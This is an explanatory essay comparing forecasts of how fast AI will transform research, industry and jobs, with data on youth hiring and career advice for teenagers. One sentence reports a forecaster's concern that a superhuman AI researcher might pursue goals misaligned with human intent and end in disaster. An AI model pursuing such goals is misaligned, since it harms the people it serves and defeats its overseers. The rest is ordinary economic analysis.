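In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warn against confusing access to AI with use of it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million. Almost a year after reasoning models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. Most American doctors said they used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

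Experts on AI can also misjudge how it will affect a profession they don't work in. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously do better within five years. Narayanan notes that official projections still show the profession growing for decades.

A superintelligence might avoid some of these delays. New companies staffed by AI could compete with firms that were slow to change, and users would have less to learn if AI needed no instructions. Getting licences, going through the courts and earning customers' trust would still take time. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from AI that people have to supervise, so it is a better guide to the next few years than to a world with superintelligence.

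### What Narayanan and Kapoor have revised

In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. They also argued that it wouldn't produce superintelligence, because an AI can't remove outside obstacles by improving its own design. But they acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if someone achieved recursive self-improvement.

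That exception has since become more prominent. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, and that people should take this possibility seriously. He still thinks no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organisation that will study both the prospects of recursive self-improvement and the obstacles to AI's effects. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to matter more than progress in AI's abilities.

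Their view of the later stages has hardly changed, but they are now less dismissive of rapid progress in the first stage. A large change in most workplaces by 2030 would refute them, but the arrival of superintelligence in 2028 would not do so alone.

The argument that adoption will be slow doesn't cover deliberate harm. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change. Chan and colleagues give the example that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make and distribute a vaccine, then give it to one patient at a time. The first effects that most people notice could therefore be harmful.

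### A century of progress in ten years

The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, both at Forethought, expect much faster change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could probably fit a century of technological progress into a decade. That decade would begin some time after AI came to contribute as much to research as all human researchers combined, which they thought likely within twenty years.

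They argue that AI first greatly increases the amount of research, that this extra research then speeds up technology in general, including robotics, and that robots finally speed up physical industry.

For the first step, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare how fast the human and AI research workforces grow. The number of human researchers rises by about 4% a year. The number of AI researchers could rise 25-fold a year, because each year the same work needs about a tenth as much compute as the year before and the supply of chips for running AI grows about 2.5-fold. In their conservative case, training runs stop growing, AI doesn't accelerate its own development, and the other trends slow down. AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

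The second step uses the same growth equation that forecasters apply to AI research, with values for the whole economy: λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. The returns to research effort are then 0.31, far below 1, because new ideas in most fields have become much harder to find. Technology in general would therefore keep accelerating only if the research workforce kept growing very fast, and AI would provide that growth.

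They calculate that making a century of progress in a decade requires 600 to 1,000 times as much research effort by the end of the decade, so effort has to double roughly every year. The conservative case far exceeds this and gives more than 300 years of progress. The table uses a simplified version of their calculation, which gives slightly lower figures. In the last column, laboratories, equipment and physical labour account for 30% of research and don't grow.

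| AI research effort multiplies each year by | Years of progress in a decade, if only thinking matters | With a fixed amount of physical resources |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 45 |
| 5 | 280 | 170 |
| 25 | 660 | 430 |

The last column assumes that extra thinking can make up for missing experiments fairly well (σ = 1). If the two are poor substitutes (σ = 0.5), total research effort can never exceed 3.3 times its starting level without more laboratories. Ten years would then bring at most about 18 years of progress, however many AI researchers there were. The argument therefore depends on much the same unknown as the debate about compute for AI experiments.

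MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to expect good substitution. AI researchers could develop theories, reanalyse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They could also spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work planning the most informative experiments. But in a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a harder scenario, in which progress depends on experiments done one after another. If each tenfold increase in researchers adds only a fixed amount to the speed of progress, they write, the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear".

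The conclusion also concerns average progress across all fields. A century of advances in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make it true even if medicine didn't advance at all. Someone waiting for a new treatment might see much less progress than the average suggests.

People would also have to make decisions much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis, which lasted 13 days, would have been over in 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the government had had to decide within 24 hours, it would have chosen a different and much riskier course.

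### Robots that build robots

In the past, a country that kept adding machines eventually ran short of workers to operate them. If AI and robots could do all the work, factories could produce the robots and parts for more factories, and a shortage of workers would no longer limit growth. Robots can't do all of this work yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that general-purpose robots were about as dexterous as an extremely drunk person, though improving rapidly.

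How fast such an industry could double depends mainly on how long a factory takes to build and how much of its output goes into further growth:

doubling time = construction time × ln 2 / ln(1 + share reinvested)

MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example in which a set of automated factories can build an equal number of new ones in two years. If 75% of the factories do that while the rest make other goods, the number of factories grows 1.75-fold every two years and doubles about every 2.5 years. If only 25% do, doubling takes more than six years. Advanced factories and power stations now take one to three years to build, not counting permits. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months. At that speed, with 75% of factories building new ones, the number would double in about a year.

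Another of their estimates starts from profits. A robot that costs $100,000 and works almost around the clock could do the work of five people who each earn $50,000. After $25,000 a year in running costs, it would pay for itself in less than six months, and its owner could then buy a second one. Robots would pay for themselves this quickly only while they are scarce. If competition between robots cut the price of manual work by 80%, the same robot would take four years to pay for itself.

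Robots would probably get cheaper too. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of total production. If robots followed that pattern, a 100,000-fold increase in total production would cut the cost of a robot from $100,000 to about $2,500.

An interview on Forethought's podcast describes an estimate based on input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others. The tables show how much steel, electricity and machinery an economy needs to produce more of them. By this estimate, the economy would double roughly once a year if labour were free, even with heavy regulation.

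Raw materials would limit this growth only later. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that using sunlight to produce 100 times as much energy as today would take about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times as much as known and estimated deposits contain. Miners would have to use much poorer ores, or engineers would have to find substitutes. MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite fruit flies, which can double their total mass in less than a week, as evidence that complex machinery could in principle copy itself far faster than factories do. But factories need planning permission, and nobody knows how to build one that reproduces as fruit flies do.

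Even rapid doubling takes time to affect the whole economy. If automated factories start with a thousandth of the world's industrial output, they need ten doublings to match it. That takes ten years at one doubling a year, or 25 years at one every 2.5 years. Investors could shorten the early part by putting in money from elsewhere, as they have with AI data centres. Permits could lengthen it, although MacAskill and Moorhouse expect countries that restrict growth to come under heavy pressure from those that don't.

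### What the figures for 2026 show

AI has spread quickly compared with earlier technologies, but it has not yet visibly transformed the economy. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) that 53% of American employees use it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it every day.

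Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That is at the low end of the range for the past two years. An economy heading for a century of progress in a decade should eventually grow several times as fast.

However, productivity growth can stay low even if AI is useful to the people who use it, because they may use it for only a small part of their work. Narayanan's slides cite an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The same estimate gives a gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made those hours about 25% more productive.

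Science is a test of what happens when people use AI more heavily. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. But 41% said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, later stages such as testing and checking become the bottleneck.

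The hours saved are self-reported, and programmers have badly misjudged how much time AI saves them. But if the scientists are right, a person who needs 33 hours instead of 40 produces about 21% more per hour. If the 16% of employees who use AI daily at work all saved as much, total output per hour would rise by about 3%. Spread over the three or four years since AI came into common use, that rise would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in productivity growth.

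These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the present. They are less relevant to MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast, which starts only once AI does as much research as all human scientists together. But the growing backlog supports one part of the slow view, because it suggests that more ideas don't automatically lead to more results.

### One drug and the years it still needs

Rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs, shows how long testing and approval can take after AI helps find a drug. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) that the first patient in a Phase 3 trial received it on 9 September 2026. Phase 3 is the last and largest round of tests before a company applies for approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well, so the drug might reach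 patients in 2029 or 2030.

The table divides a wait of that length into steps. The durations are invented for illustration and don't come from the rentosertib trial.

| Step | Time now | Time with superintelligence | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting patients | 18 months | 6 months | Clinics have to examine people, who have to agree to take part |
| Treating and observing the last patient | 12 months | 12 months | The disease and any side effects develop at their own pace |
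| Analysing the data | 3 months | A few days | Almost nothing |
| Review by the regulator | 10 months | 2 months | Officials have to reach a decision and follow legal procedures |
| Total | 43 months | About 20 months | |

In this example, superintelligence cuts the analysis from months to days but only roughly halves the total time. The year of observation is the hardest part to shorten. If doctors need to know whether a drug slows a disease over twelve months, even a brilliant researcher has to wait twelve months to find out.

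A better drug could make the trial smaller, because the number of patients needed to show that a drug works falls with the square of its effect. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. But a trial still needs about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing a side effect that occurs in one patient in a thousand.

Researchers might also find an early sign in the blood or lungs that reliably predicts how patients will fare a year later. They would first have to follow some patients for the full year to confirm this, and a simulation of the human body would need the same kind of check. Once regulators trusted such methods, they could approve later drugs much faster than the first ones.

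Other delays depend on political choices. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine against COVID-19. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration held their key meeting on the vaccine almost a month after its Phase 3 results were announced, possibly because the agency has to give at least 15 days' public notice. A legislature could quickly shorten that notice period. It could also let patients take drugs after less testing, though more patients might then be harmed.

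AI might save more time before the final trial than during it. Many drugs fail only after years of tests, and a superintelligence that could predict these failures would let companies test better candidates from the start. Each drug would still need its own trials, but companies can run trials of different drugs at the same time.

MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly defend their forecast by arguing that a fixed delay of a few years would postpone the decade of rapid progress without preventing it. Suppose superintelligence arrives at the end of 2028 and spends six months designing and preparing new drugs, early trials take a year, and the final steps take another 20 months. The first of these drugs would reach patients in early 2032, and hundreds of others could follow soon afterwards. Drugs for rare diseases would arrive more slowly, because the trials for each disease would need volunteers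 from the same small group of patients.

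## What someone now in their teens should expect

A person who is 15 in December 2026 will probably leave school in 2029, could finish a four-year degree in 2033, and will be 34 at the end of 2045. Forecasts differ on what AI will be able to do by each date, so the table shows three scenarios.

On the fast course, a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect. Superintelligence follows in 2028, based on the central estimates in the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast, which put less than six months between the two. The middle course starts from Kwa's model at METR, in which AI does almost all AI research by late 2032. The slow course combines Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations need decades to adapt. Entries in italics are interpolations that no forecaster has made, so they deserve less trust than the rest.

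| End of | Age | Fast course | Middle course | Slow course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 16 | Lifland and colleagues: a superhuman AI researcher exists | *AI does more than half of AI research tasks* | *AI is a common tool that people have to check* |
| 2030 | 19 | *Superintelligence is about two years old; few people outside AI companies work with it directly* | *AI does more than nine tenths of AI research tasks* | Narayanan and Kapoor: most workplaces have not changed much |
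| 2032 | 21 | *The first medicines designed by superintelligence reach patients* | Kwa: AI does over 99% of AI research | *Some firms have reorganised around AI* |
| 2035 | 24 | *Technology has advanced by decades since 2028* | Kwa: AI research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high as in 2026 | *Many junior desk jobs consist of supervising AI* |
| 2040 | 29 | *Robots do much of the work in new factories* | *Superintelligence exists, and most desk work has changed* | Erdil: AI can do all remote work |
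| 2045 | 34 | *Robots do most physical work, if automated factories double every year* | *Robots and new medicines are spreading quickly* | *Firms, schools and courts are still adapting* |

Other forecasts give dates between those in the table's columns. For example, in the AI Futures Model's faster scenarios from earlier in 2026, superintelligence arrives in about mid-2031, when this person will be 19 or 20. For someone who is 18 now, every age in the table is three years higher.

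The fast and middle forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. A three-year pause starting in early 2027 would move the first stage of the fast course from age 16 to about 19. Lifland and colleagues want such a pause because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher's goals match what people intend, which is called aligning it. If they are right, the fast course could end in a disaster that no choice of career would protect anyone from.

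### The stages as seen from school and work

The automated coder is the stage that students can already see coming. AI can solve any programming exercise a school is likely to set, so a finished program no longer proves that a student can write one. In a student's first job at a software company, AI would write nearly all the code. People would decide what to build, find out whether customers liked it and take responsibility if it failed.

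Students would see almost no sign of a superhuman AI researcher, because it would work inside an AI company. They might notice only that AI tools were improving faster, so that a tool that did their coursework badly in autumn did it well by spring. Teachers, nurses and shop assistants would have much the same working day as before. The early signs, such as the faster pace that METR measured at Anthropic, are also inside the companies.

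Top-expert-dominating AI would affect students much more directly. It would answer questions better than professors in almost every subject, and a degree would no longer show employers that a graduate could do something AI couldn't. Employers might still hire people where the law requires a human signature, where clients want to meet someone, or where there are too few chips to run the AI. Mathematics students are closest to this stage, since AI has solved famous problems that their professors couldn't. Most office workers are further from it, since none of the leading models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

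Superintelligence would produce discoveries faster than people could study them. A physics student might hear about an open question in the first lecture and find that AI had settled it before the exam, with an explanation that the lecturer couldn't fully follow. Mathematicians had an early experience of this in November with the Riemann proof. A junior employee might spend the day carrying out plans that nobody in the building could check. People would still have to pass laws, agree to take part in drug trials and decide what they wanted the AI to do.

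The physical world would change last, though driverless taxis already operate in some cities. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions medicine that greatly extends healthy life and enough wealth for everyone to live in a way today's billionaires would envy. It also mentions new weapons of mass destruction and autocracies that rely on AI. Politics would affect which of these a 24-year-old saw first as much as technology would.

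### Why the stages will overlap

Each stage will begin at different times in different places. In the middle scenario, a 21-year-old in 2032 might work in a hospital that has a booking system from 2015 and an AI that reads scans better than any doctor. At the same time, AI companies might hardly need human researchers any more.

In Kwa's model, the change would take several years even inside those companies. Kwa also assumes that the number of human researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by only 10% a year. The companies would hire faster than ever while AI took over more of the work, and hiring would then slow sharply in the year this person left school.

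The fast and slow courses can also look alike in daily life. In 2028 a 17-year-old might have the same timetable, teachers and weekend job on either course, even though on the fast one a superintelligence would already be running in a data centre. Measurements from AI companies would show the difference years before changes in the classroom did.

### What has happened to young workers so far

The most detailed evidence comes from the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or help with, then compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with that in June 2026.

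Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. If each side had started with 1,000 young workers, the exposed jobs would now have 890 and the others 1,100. The study reports a 19% gap because 890 is 19% below 1,100. This gap doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%, and experienced workers in exposed jobs had no comparable gap.

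Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young people, and the rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, but not where they mostly use it to help with tasks they do themselves. One possible reason, according to the economists' own summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), is that AI is good at knowledge that people have written down, which is most of what a new graduate brings, and worse at knowledge that comes from practice.

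The study can't show that AI caused the gap, and critics disputed that interpretation as soon as the first version appeared (Fortune, 2026). Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the diagnosis flawed. One rival explanation is that higher interest rates hurt the same industries. Another is that working from home gives firms less reason to take on young people (Dobson, 2026, *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*). Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested both explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, before and after allowing for other differences.

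| Differences allowed for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Working from home | 15 |
| Share of workers with a college education | 9 |
| All three | 8 |

Interest rates and remote work explain little of the gap, but education accounts for about half. The estimate of the remaining gap, 8 points, is too uncertain to rule out zero. Something other than AI may have gone wrong for graduates, or AI may be hurting graduates especially because it does the kind of work they train for. If AI is the cause, adjusting for education removes part of the effect that the economists want to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which makes the first explanation less convincing. But some of the gap opened before ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys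 than in ADP's data.

Other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy. In France, the central bank and the business school HEC Paris studied more than 1,500 occupations. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that permanent hires at ages 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI between November 2022 and March 2026, and by 7.5% in the least exposed. The difference was much smaller for older workers. The most exposed occupations include translators, journalists and economic analysts. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that the decline amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires of young people a year.

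The French data also show that young people in the most exposed occupations now leave permanent jobs 23% less often, which offsets part of the fall in hiring. Suppose 1,000 young people used to join these occupations each year and 1,000 used to leave. Now 720 would join and 770 would leave, so the occupations would lose 50 young workers a year, rather than the 280 they would lose if departures had not fallen. When fewer people leave, firms have fewer vacancies to fill, so hiring can fall even if AI has no effect. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, 2026) finds no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

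Canadian data give less support to the view that AI has reduced youth hiring. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew from November 2022 to December 2025 whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. In November 2026, a newer study by the agency found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

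But the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people now have more trouble getting into exposed occupations. The Logic reports that the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers widened from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025, with almost no difference in how often people lost or left their jobs.

Canadian teenagers have fared worst. In *The Weakest Link*, Royer and Tapp (2026) report an unemployment rate above 20% at ages 15 to 19 by mid-2026, and attribute more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring. Few people of that age work as programmers or translators, so AI is unlikely to be the main cause. Youth unemployment as a whole averaged about 13.8% in 2025, close to its 35-year average, but it rose to that level without a recession (Business Data Lab, 2026).

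In all three countries, young people find it harder to get a first job, while those who have one mostly keep it. AI is probably part of the reason in the occupations most exposed to it, but nobody has measured how large a part.

### The fall in computer science enrolment

American students have already reacted to AI by turning away from computing. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, and by 18% over two years, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). That implies a fall of about 7% in the first year, so the decline is getting faster. Graduate enrolment in the subject fell by 27% over the same two years. The decline is specific to the subject, since undergraduate enrolment as a whole rose slightly.

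These figures reflect students' expectations, which may be wrong. Students who start in 2026 will graduate in 2030. On the fast course, they would enter a profession that AI had already taken over. On the slow course, they would face fewer competitors than earlier classes did, and companies might lack people who understand their systems. Students who switch to law or finance may gain little, because those fields are also highly exposed to AI.

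### A long degree

The value of a degree depends on the course. As an invented example, suppose a four-year degree costs $40,000 in fees and $120,000 in lost wages, and then raises earnings by $20,000 a year. A student who graduates in 2033 recovers the $160,000 by 2041, at about age 30.

On the slow course, if the higher earnings last until 2050, they total $340,000 and leave the student $180,000 ahead. On the middle course, if they last only until the end of 2036, the student recovers $70,000 and ends $90,000 behind. On the fast course, the degree may never raise earnings. But the student would also give up less in wages by studying, because an office job taken at 18 might have disappeared within a year or so. A student who lost only one year's wages would end $70,000 behind.

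With these numbers, the degree is a good investment for anyone who thinks the slow course of AI progress has more than about a one in three chance. The threshold is lower for a cheaper degree and higher for a longer one. The calculation leaves out what students learn and enjoy, which may matter more if AI makes everyone rich. It also treats a dollar as equally useful whichever course AI takes, though savings could be worth far more than usual to someone who had lost their job and whose government shared little of the new wealth.

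Medicine takes the longest to train for. An American who starts college in 2029 would finish medical school in 2037 and the shortest specialist training in 2040, at 29. On the fast course, they would spend all those years training for a job that kept changing. Still, patients may want a human to examine them and make the final decision, and AI might help doctors more than it replaces them. According to Statistics Canada figures in Canadian HR Reporter's *How many Canadian workers are using GenAI?*, 53.8% of workers in jobs that are exposed to AI but likely to be assisted by it, such as medicine and engineering, already use it at work.

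### A trade

Skilled trades are much less exposed to today's AI. In the same Canadian figures, AI use is 14.2% in low-exposure occupations such as these. A study of 923 occupations, reported by ChannelWise, estimates that AI could automate less than a tenth of the work in technical, craft and industrial production jobs, compared with more than a quarter in law, finance, engineering and IT.

An electrician who starts a four-year apprenticeship in 2029 would qualify in 2033. On the slow course, the qualification leads to decades of work, though perhaps at lower pay than a degree would bring. On the middle course, the trade probably does better than most desk jobs through the 2030s, because replacing electricians requires robots that can work in cramped and unfamiliar buildings.

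On the fast course, what someone now in their teens should expect depends on robots. Leanage and Mehdi, in *Potential occupational exposure to artificial intelligence and automation among certified journeypersons*, distinguish AI, which takes on complex mental tasks, from automation by simpler machines. Low exposure to one doesn't protect a worker from the other, or from robots that combine the two. Suppose automated factories produced a thousandth of world industrial output in 2030. Their output would match the rest of industry when this person is 29 if it doubled every year, or 44 if it doubled every two and a half years. Demand for electricians might rise first, because the new data centres and factories would need wiring. But office workers who had lost their jobs might retrain for the same trades and push wages down.

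### An early start at work

Starting work at 18 earns wages before the later stages reach most workplaces, so it looks best on the fast course. It also gives practical experience, which seems to have protected workers so far. Among Americans aged 26 to 30, the gap between the occupations most and least exposed to AI was about 5 percentage points, compared with 18 points among those aged 22 to 25.

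Experience may be only part of the explanation. Many of those older workers already had jobs before ChatGPT came out, and firms have cut hiring more than they have dismissed people. If getting hired matters more than years of practice, an early start helps on the middle course too, unless AI soon does the whole job. On the slow course, someone who skips college to start early may later regret it, since many professions would still require a degree in the 2040s.

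Finding a job is the harder problem, as Canada's teenage unemployment rate shows. Young people also can't count on being better with AI than older workers. In the jobs Statistics Canada studied that are exposed to AI but assisted by it, 39.1% of workers aged 15 to 24 used AI, compared with 56.9% of those aged 25 to 54.

A 15-year-old doesn't have to choose between college and a trade yet. By the time university and apprenticeship places open in 2029, it should be clear whether the fast forecast was roughly right. Until then, studying subjects such as mathematics and writing keeps both options open with little sacrifice. An 18-year-old has to decide without that information, and so has more reason to prefer a course that is cheap, short or easy to leave and resume.
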